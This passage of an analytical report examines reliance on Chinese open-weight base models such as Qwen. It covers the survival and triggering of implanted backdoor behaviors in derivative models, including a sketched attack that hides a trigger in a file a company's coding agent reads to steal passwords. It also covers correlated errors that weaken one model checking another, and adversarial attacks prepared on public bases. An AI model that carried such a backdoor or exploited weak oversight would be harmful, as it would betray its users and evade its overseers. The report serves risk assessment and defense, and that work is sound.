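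These figures understate how fast current use can change, because they compare a new model with years of accumulated downloads. At February's rate, the nine largest publishers would have had about 450 million downloads in 60 days, 6% of them from the four Qwen3.5 models. Customers of hosting services switch faster, since they only need to specify a different model name. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data. A compromised release could therefore reach a large share of hosted traffic within weeks while making up very little of total downloads.

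### Published estimates

No published estimate seems to combine exposure, survival and triggers in this way. Nguyen and colleagues came closest by tracing the derivatives of 16,977 flagged models on Hugging Face. Only 136 of the models had declared derivatives. The scanner had also flagged 43 of those 419 derivatives.

The figure of 43 out of 419, or 10%, does not measure how often an implanted behavior survives, because the scanner looks mainly for dangerous code in model files and hidden changes to a model's design, not for behavior learned in training. Saving a model in a safer file format can remove some of these flags but would leave an implanted behavior in place. Many derivatives also had no scan. The study covers exposure well, however, and found references to flagged models in 5,040 software projects.

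*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 of 109,211 models, or 90%, to 161 original models. Each original had an average of about 611 descendants, or 0.6% of all the models in the study, but 26 of them had more than 1,000 each. These counts give a barely used model the same weight as a popular one.

The spread of a flaw is easier to estimate in ordinary software because a program that includes a faulty library usually includes the fault as well. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) maps 13,486 software components used with language models and finds that a critical flaw reaches an average of 237.8 of them (1.8%) at the third step of a dependency chain. A similar count for derivative models would also have to be multiplied by the probability that the implanted behavior survives in a derivative.

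The simulation of 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks in *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) is closer in form to the calculation here. A bank's risk of damage depends on how much of its work goes through a compromised supplier and how much it relies on AI. The most connected supplier serves 194 of the banks. But all the data are synthetic, and Leytes warns against using the results as forecasts for real institutions. The simulated suppliers also eventually fix the problem, whereas a publisher can't fix weights that users have already downloaded.

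### Which uncertainty matters most

The table below starts from the case of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an active share of 0.05%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Resulting active share | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in fine-tuned models | 2% to 99% | 0.042% to 0.055% | 1.3 |
| Exposed share | 1% to 5.7% | 0.008% to 0.047% | 5.7 |
| Deployments that meet the trigger | One in a million to all | 0.000005% to 4.7% | 1 million |

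The low value for exposure is the 3,027 declared fine-tunes divided by the roughly 292,000 derivatives of Alibaba, Google and Meta models. The low value for survival comes from Zhan and colleagues, whose trigger worked in 20% of tests on a 7-billion-weight model when placed at random, but in only 2% when placed at the first possible point. Survival and triggers are therefore not fully independent, since a behavior may survive for some trigger placements and not others.

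The active share depends far more on the trigger than on any other factor. A publisher could choose a trigger that appears in every conversation about a certain country, or a phrase that nobody would type by accident. More data about the ecosystem can't narrow the range of possible shares until somebody finds the trigger. Hosting companies that had kept records could then search them for it.

An implanted behavior can also do a lot of harm with a small active share. An attacker who wanted one company's passwords could put the trigger in a file that the company's coding agent would read. The behavior would need to work only in that agent, and its active share across the ecosystem would be close to zero.

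Exposure affects the inherited share most. Survival has little effect in the table because only a quarter of use is assumed to involve fine-tuned or merged models. If these models accounted for 80% of use, with the rest split evenly between unchanged and compressed copies, the inherited share would range from 1.2% to 5.6% across the same survival values.

The most useful measurement would be a count of requests or tokens by exact checkpoint and route. Hosting and cloud companies could report how much traffic goes to each unchanged model, its compressed copies and its fine-tuned descendants. A survey of companies that run their own models could cover much of the remaining traffic. These counts would replace both the download-based exposure figure and the assumed split between routes, and would show whether better survival experiments are worth the cost.

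## Shared failures across models with the same base

A common-mode failure is the failure of many systems at once because they share a component. It can happen without anyone implanting a behavior. If a popular Qwen checkpoint misreads a certain kind of invoice, every product built on it may do the same.

Suppose ten companies sell assistants that each fail on 5% of requests. In one case, their failures are independent. In the other, all ten share a base that makes them fail on the same 4% of requests, and each product also fails on about 1% of the remaining requests for reasons specific to that product.

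| For any one request | Independent failures | Common base |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given product fails | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that no product fails | 60% | 86% |
| Chance that at least five fail | 0.006% | 4% |
| Chance that all ten fail | About 1 in 10 trillion | 4% |

A customer who tests one product would see no difference between the two cases. An insurer that covers all ten would pay the same amount on average, but with a common base it would sometimes face ten claims at once. The exposure formula can estimate how much usage a flaw affects, but not how the failures cluster.

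### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that algorithmic monoculture can be harmful even without a shock of this kind.

In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank separately, the second firm can often still hire its own first choice, and it may notice a good candidate whom the first firm missed.

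Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 1 and 0 to either firm. The firms' own rankings put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With a standard formula for ranking errors, the Mallows model, the average value of each firm's hire is:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both rank candidates themselves | 1.684 | 1.684 |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 1.737 | 1.662 |
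| Both use the algorithm | 1.673 | 1.673 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions. But the loss in this example is less than 1%, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave in the hiring market it analyzes. The mechanism also depends on firms competing for the same candidates, which most companies that build on Qwen don't do.

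In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) ask whether systems with common components fail the same people, which is closer to the invoice example. They divide the observed rate at which all systems fail together by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For two of the ten assistants above, the expected rate is 0.25% and the actual rate with a common base is about 4%, so the ratio is about 16.

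In the experiments, models trained on the same people's credit or census records generally had more joint failures than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown the difference.

The results for common base models were mixed. Image classifiers built on OpenAI's CLIP had fewer joint failures than classifiers trained from scratch, perhaps because CLIP's broad training kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of a small dataset. With the language model RoBERTa, joint failures were most common when the researchers froze the whole base and trained only a small classifier on top. But a method that left 99.92% of the base's weights unchanged produced about as many joint failures as full fine-tuning, so the number of unchanged weights is a poor guide to how often derivatives will fail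 together. These models only classified images and text, so products that generate text may behave differently.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly on HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

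On the Hugging Face questions, two models agreed more often if they shared a developer (by 6.6 percentage points) or an architecture (by 7.6 points). But even unrelated models of average accuracy agreed about 27 points more often than random guessing would predict. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Models can share an architecture without sharing weights, and one pair on HELM suggests that shared weights can matter much more. When Llama 3.1 70B and a Llama 3.2 vision model that appears to build on it both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

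Almost every model tends to choose certain wrong options, so random guessing is too low a baseline for measuring agreement. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincided. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, they still found more agreement than expected, about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

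The researchers also compared the writing of each pair of models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together. Compression saves more space when the texts share more patterns. After adjusting for how often each character appeared, they found excess agreement of 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in writing style could therefore help a company choose a backup model, although the study doesn't show that they cause models to fail differently.

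Two other studies compare models from the same family with models from different families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 language models, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The table gives the correlation between the models' errors, where 1 means two models always failed on the same questions.

| Study | Questions | Same family | Different families |
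|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixed subjects | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

*Hidden Clones* estimates that its 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. None of these studies looks separately at derivatives of a single checkpoint. Models in one family often have separately trained weights, so the studies' figures probably understate how often such derivatives fail together.

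Chen also tested a larger group of 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition math problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.1% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the benchmark's answer key would also count as a joint failure. Still, choosing among these models' answers could not have solved any of those 17 problems.

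Models can make highly correlated errors without sharing a defect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who correctly gave every event a 20% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

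Common mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a score called CAPA:

*κ* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is how often two models agree and *c*ₑ is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²/3). If they actually agree on 91%, their score is about 0.52.

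Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge answers from 39 models without showing them the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). A company that uses one Qwen model to check another may therefore miss some of the second model's mistakes.

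### Attacks developed on a public base

Anyone can download an open-weight base model and use it to search for adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail. If these inputs also work on private models derived from it, an attacker can prepare an attack without querying the private model.

Experiments show that such attacks can carry over. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes tests with 352 classifiers that researchers had fine-tuned from 21 families of public models. The researchers varied what the attacker knew about each classifier, such as its base and how it was fine-tuned. The paper concludes that knowledge of the public base makes its derivatives vulnerable.

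*TransferBreaker* (2026) examines attacks on speech recognition systems when the attacker has the public base model but not the private model fine-tuned from it. Training the private model on attacks made against the base protected it much better than ordinary adversarial training did. Developers of derivative models can therefore use the base for defense, but only if they know which base they are using.

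*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that an attack that defeats one public defense can also work against private defenses hardened in a similar way. Because this shared weakness is linked to the hardening method, changing the base model alone might not remove it.

This evidence comes mostly from classifiers and speech recognition, and doesn't establish how often attacks on Qwen would work against private chatbots or agents built on Qwen. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, which makes some transfer plausible. But a product may have its own instructions, filters and tools, and any of these could stop an attack that works on the model alone.

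### Random rewards and Qwen's math scores

Reliance on Qwen has already caused a shared failure in AI research. Many researchers studying reinforcement learning for mathematics used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) showed that this model could improve greatly even when its rewards were unrelated to whether its answers were right.

Shao and colleagues used a training method called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, the training program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the higher-rewarded solutions more likely. Normally, a correct answer earns a 1. They replaced this rule with weaker or deliberately wrong ones and measured the change in performance on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

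| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards give no information about which solution is correct, so training on them should not teach a model mathematics. Llama and OLMo models gained little from this training or got worse.

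Shao and colleagues later attributed Qwen's gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token at 50% can rise only to 60%, while a token at 90% is effectively unrestricted because its limit would be 108%. Clipping therefore restrains unlikely tokens more and can strengthen the model's existing behavior.

One such habit was writing Python code to work through a problem, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterward. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, for an overall average of 49.4%. If every answer had used code and accuracy with code had stayed the same, the average would have risen by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%, so the switch to code alone can't explain the full 21.4-point gain.

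In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found another possible cause, benchmark contamination, which means that a model has seen the test problems before. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word. A model can't do this regularly without contamination.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
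|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each. The complete absence of memorized text from the two most recent problem sets fits with their release after the Qwen2.5 models. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, in which random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024 but no uninformative or incorrect reward added more than 4.5 points on AIME 2025.

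Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on these problems, while random rewards produced no reliable gain. They also found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the prompt format. In a related criticism, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat the original model's score with a few worked examples in its prompt.

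Contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards, however. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such gains in Llama models too, and calculates that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything useful. The paper argues that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded by luck.

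Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that explanation with two versions of OLMo 2, one saved at the end of pretraining and the other after a little midtraining. Both trained on the same solutions to newly generated problems, with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which version had written the solutions, while the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. The best run reached 80%, but results varied widely between runs, so the averages are more informative. Since both versions saw the same lucky rewards, some of the difference must come from what the model had already learned.

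*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) still favors memorization as the cause, proposing that the training activates answers stored in Qwen's weights.

Whatever the cause, a large gain on Qwen no longer shows that a training method works in general. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards a model for matching its own most common answer and another that trains it on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed to improve models from other families. Ten papers that test different methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500 therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent results would.

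This does not invalidate every result based on Qwen. On the new arithmetic problems, correct rewards raised Qwen's performance above the best of 16 attempts by the original model, so the training did more than help the model recall memorized answers. Both teams recommended testing other model families, and Wu and colleagues also recommended using uncontaminated problems.

### How far the software comparison goes

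Computer security experts worried about monoculture long before language models. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance let one flaw endanger most of the world's computers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

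Geer's argument applies to open-weight models in that an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular base model can try to exploit it in many products. But derivatives differ from one another more than copies of Windows do. Fine-tuning can weaken a flaw in one product and leave it intact in another, so the same input may not work against all of them.

The CrowdStrike comparison is weaker because downloaded weights don't update automatically. CrowdStrike could send one bad file to millions of computers within minutes, but a bad Qwen release could cause a similarly sudden outage only for customers of hosting services and users of software that fetches the latest version.

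The lack of updates also makes repair slower. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, although many customers still had to fix their computers by hand. If researchers found a serious flaw in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba could publish a corrected checkpoint, but the maker of each derivative would have to notice it, repeat the fine-tuning and persuade customers to switch. Many uploaders have abandoned their derivatives and would probably never update them.

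### Advantages and limits of a common base

A widely used base also gets more scrutiny. Researchers discovered that Qwen had memorized math problems partly because so many of them were training the same few checkpoints, and a similar problem in an obscure model might have gone unnoticed. But this scrutiny is mainly limited to what people already measure, so thousands of math experiments could miss a flaw that appears only when an agent reads a certain kind of file.

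A flaw in one Qwen checkpoint may be absent from another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced more than twice as many MATH-500 problems as Qwen2.5-7B, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from the misleading rewards. However, Wu and colleagues found similar memorization in Qwen3.

The best argument against expecting too much from a change of base is that unrelated models also share errors. If two models both fail because a question is hard or because the internet repeats the same mistake, replacing one of them with a Llama model may change little. But studies of correlated errors mostly measure failures on ordinary test questions, not flaws that arose in one checkpoint's training. A model with independently trained weights protects much better against those training flaws, unless it learned them from text that the first model generated.

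## Western open-weight models as replacements

By December 2026, American and European publishers offered open-weight models with anywhere from a few hundred million to more than a trillion parameters. How well they could replace Chinese base models depended mostly on size. Between about 7 and 250 billion parameters, the leading Western models had at least as many downloads as the leading Chinese ones. Chinese models were far ahead from 1 to 5 billion parameters, the most downloaded range, and above 250 billion, where the most capable models are.

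A replacement has to run on the same hardware. A company that runs Qwen3-4B on phones can't switch to a better model ten times the size. Developers who use several Qwen models also want a family with a similar range of sizes. The license has to allow commercial use and redistribution. The model also needs to handle the customer's languages, work with common training and serving software, and cost about as much to run. Moving an existing product to a new model also takes work.

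### Models below 130 billion weights

The table lists the main Western candidates in the sizes that most developers can fine-tune. For mixture-of-experts models, the number in brackets is how many weights are active for each token.

| Model | Publisher | Published | Weights, in billions | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Google | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 | Google's own terms |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | 21 (3.6) and 117 (5.1) | Apache 2.0 |
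| Granite 4.0 | IBM | October 2025 | 0.35 to 32 | Apache 2.0 |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | November 2025 | 7 and 32 | Apache 2.0 |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral | December 2025 | 3, 8 and 14 | Apache 2.0 |
| Trinity Nano and Mini | Arcee AI | December 2025 | 6 (1) and 26 (3) | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | December 2025 | 32 (3) | Nvidia's own terms |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | March 2026 | 120 (12) | Nvidia's own terms |
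| Muse Glimmer | Meta | August 2026 | 30 | Apache 2.0 |

Most of these models have the same license as Qwen3, so licensing is rarely an obstacle. Language coverage varies more. Alibaba lists 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3, and Google lists more than 140 for Gemma 3. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 mainly on English, so it could replace Qwen in an American research project but not in a product for Arabic speakers.

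Muse Glimmer is the newest model in the table. According to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), Meta designed it for agents that run continuously on a personal computer, and it fits on a single consumer graphics card. It comes in only one size, so it can replace Qwen3-32B but not the small Qwen models.

ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Glimmer 30B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists four offers from three hosting companies on December 2, the cheapest at $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens in Park's July comparison. A customer who pays by the token could therefore pay more after switching from DeepSeek V4 Flash to Muse Glimmer 30B, but someone who runs the model on their own computer would not pay the hosted price.

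OpenAI's gpt-oss models are becoming outdated. None of the releases OpenAI listed between September 22 and November 4, 2026 was an open-weight successor. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 six months after gpt-oss.

The best comparisons at these sizes date from around the end of 2025, and they show a small gap. On an index of test results, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* placed gpt-oss-120b slightly behind China's MiniMax M2, which has about 230 billion weights, roughly twice as many. Ai2's own tests put Olmo 3's larger reasoning model close to Qwen3-32B. These results show that Western publishers can match Chinese models of similar size, but they don't show that the same models still do so a year later.

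### The largest models

American publishers released most of their largest open-weight models in the second half of 2026. The startup Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling on July 14. The model has 952 billion weights and accepts text, images and audio, according to Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026).

In mid-October, Meta released Muse Spark Open and the startup Reflection AI announced its first model, Beam. SnipVote's *Muse Spark Open, the Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries, reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without these two models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert judged that the two models had cut the gap between the best American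 and Chinese models roughly in half.

Muse Spark Open led American models for less than two months. On November 5, Thinking Machines introduced Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active. It planned to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 a week later, after outside safety testing (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, which has 1.1 trillion weights.

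The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is larger still, with 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At 8 bits per weight, it needs about 3,000 gigabytes of memory, while Ergo needs about 1,100.

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models. In the table below, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench test agents that write software and use a command line, while AutomationBench and GDPval test professional work. Higher scores are better.

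| Model | Country | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 89.0 |
| Ergo | United States | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 | 86.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 | 87.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 | 88.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 59.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 86.7 |
| Muse Spark Open | United States | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 | 86.3 |
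| Beam | United States | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 | 81.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 78.7 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself, and it left out DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Qwen models. But the AutomationBench scores come from an independent leaderboard, and they also put Ergo just behind Kimi. On Briefcase-AA, another independent test, Ergo has a rating of 1,615 and Kimi 1,672. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale from chess, Ergo's work would win about 42% of direct comparisons with Kimi's.

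Kimi beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon reports but loses on all three of Amazon's private ones. On the private software tasks, for example, Ergo scores 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon considers these tasks the most objective because it kept their data out of training. But they come from Amazon's own businesses, and Amazon may have trained Ergo on similar work. Kimi could also be better prepared for well-known public tests than for unfamiliar tasks.

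The second explanation has some support. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. If Chinese models lose more ground than Western ones on private tests, public scores exaggerate their lead. The study doesn't separate models by country, so it can't show whether they do.

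The gap also depends on the task. All the open-weight models except Nemotron 3 Ultra score between 81.9 and 89.0 on GDPval, while their Terminal-Bench scores range from 4.5 to 63.3. GDPval may be too easy to separate strong models, since Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scores only 84.4. Still, companies have several Western models to choose from for drafting documents, but Ergo is the only Western model close to the Chinese leaders for agents that work alone at a command line.

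Ergo was cheaper and faster than Kimi on Amazon's private software tasks, averaging $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task against Kimi's $1.58 and 21.7 minutes. Kimi is no longer especially cheap for a Chinese model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives its price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Ergo may take more work to run outside Amazon's cloud because Amazon optimized it for its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easy it will initially be to run elsewhere. Ergo does support vLLM and SGLang, the two most popular programs for serving open-weight models.

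Mistral remains the main European candidate. Its Large 4 is behind Ergo on most of Amazon's tests but ahead of Muse Spark Open on all four tests in the table. Lambert gave Large 4 an index score of 38 when Mistral announced it in October. On what appears to be the same index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Inkling 2 Small scored 31.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines results from several tests, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

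| On December 3, 2026 | Score | First closed model to reach that score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

The leading Chinese open-weight model was therefore about three months behind the best closed models, and the leading American one about six. A model's lag grows by a day every day, even if nobody releases anything new. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and its lag reached 93 days only because 29 more days passed.

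The 84-day difference between Kimi and Ergo is less precise than it sounds, because the best closed score rises in jumps when a company releases a new model. Claude Fable 5 scored at least 323 but less than 337, so a model that beat it by one point could appear up to 84 days closer to the frontier than Ergo. Ergo scored 14 points below Kimi, which scored 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

American open-weight models have been closer to the frontier before. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Ergo was 175, the longest lag of the four.

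Other measurements put the best open-weight models of any country about four months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and calculates that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

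These lags describe the largest models and are weak evidence about the much smaller ones that most derivatives start from. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Kimi doesn't matter to someone who wants to sort support emails. Small models also hold less knowledge and skill than large ones however well their publishers train them, which probably limits how much better one publisher's small models can be than another's.

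### Adoption by size

Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most-downloaded models in each size class show where developers already use Western models. The shares below are calculated from those lists, which run to May 23, 2026.

| Weights | Western share of the top ten's downloads | Most-downloaded Western model | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 38% | Gemma 3 1B | March 2025 |
| 1 to 5 billion | 19% | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | September 2024 |
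| 7 to 9 billion | 55% | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 |
| 10 to 50 billion | 51% | gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 55% | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | July 2024 |
| 100 to 250 billion | 75% | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 |
| Over 250 billion | 21% | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 |

The Western share is lowest among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the size class with the most downloads. This reflects low adoption rather than a lack of Western models, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the smallest Ministral 3 and some Granite models all fall in this class. None of them was in the top ten, where all three Western entries were versions of Llama 3.2.

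Most Western downloads also go to old models. The Western entries on these lists had 905 million downloads, but those published in 2025 or later had only 177 million of them. Qwen models released since April 2025 had 594 million. Interconnects noted at the start of 2026 that Llama was still by far the most-downloaded Western family, although Meta no longer updated or supported it.

OpenAI has been the most successful newcomer. Its models had 79 million downloads between July 2025 and spring 2026, compared with 118 million for DeepSeek. Lambert and Brand report that by then OpenAI's few models were getting more monthly downloads than Mistral's whole catalog.

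Two American models had exceptionally high adoption for their size. On the Relative Adoption Metric, gpt-oss-120b still scored about 20 after 180 days, while Nemotron 3 Super scored 19 after two weeks and 11 after 60 days.

But these scores are relative to the tenth-ranked model in a size class with weak competition. That model had only 3.5 million lifetime downloads in May 2026, and no Nemotron checkpoint had reached that total. GLM-5, a Chinese model in the next size class up, also scored about 20 after 30 days. The scores show that developers will quickly try a good American model, but not that such models are displacing Qwen.

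The American newcomers look much weaker when measured by total downloads. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, Nvidia's models had 30.7 million downloads, Ai2's 14.8 million and IBM's 8.6 million. All the American newcomers except OpenAI had about 56 million combined, while Qwen had 153.6 million in February 2026 alone.

The download lists end before the late-2026 releases of Muse Glimmer, Inkling, Muse Spark Open and Ergo, so they don't show whether these models changed reliance on Chinese base models. Muse Glimmer is the most likely of the four to affect derivatives, because the other three are far too large for most developers to fine-tune.

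### Training from scratch and published data

Some models from Western companies are fine-tunes of Chinese models, so anyone replacing a Chinese base has to check the origin of the specific checkpoint. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 from scratch, but some earlier models with Nemotron in their names were fine-tunes of Llama or Qwen. OpenAI, Google, Ai2, IBM and Arcee all trained their models in the first table from scratch.

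Outsiders can check such statements with the independence tests by Sally Zhu and colleagues. The tests could reveal, for example, whether Ergo started from a Chinese model, but not which models wrote its training text. Outsiders need the training data to determine that.

Few publishers of open-weight models release their training data. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided all the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists some publishers that do release data and code, including Ai2 with Olmo, Hugging Face with SmolLM and the Marin project. Nvidia releases much, but not all, of Nemotron's data. OpenAI and Google publish no training data for gpt-oss or Gemma 3.

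A researcher with the training data can search it for a suspected trigger or count how much of it a particular teacher model generated. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints saved during training, which let others see when a behavior first appeared. These are the best available checks on a publisher's honesty, although a search could miss a trigger that nobody suspects.

Ai2 and Nvidia disclosed that they trained Olmo 3 and Nemotron partly on text generated by Chinese models. A publisher that discloses nothing about its training data may have used just as much, so openness can make a model look more reliant on Chinese models than its rivals.

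The models that are easiest to inspect are fairly small. Olmo 3 has at most 32 billion weights, while the strongest Western model, Ergo, has more than 30 times as many. Amazon calls Ergo "fully open-weights", which covers the weights but not the training data. No Western model currently leads in both capability and openness.

### Who pays for Western open models

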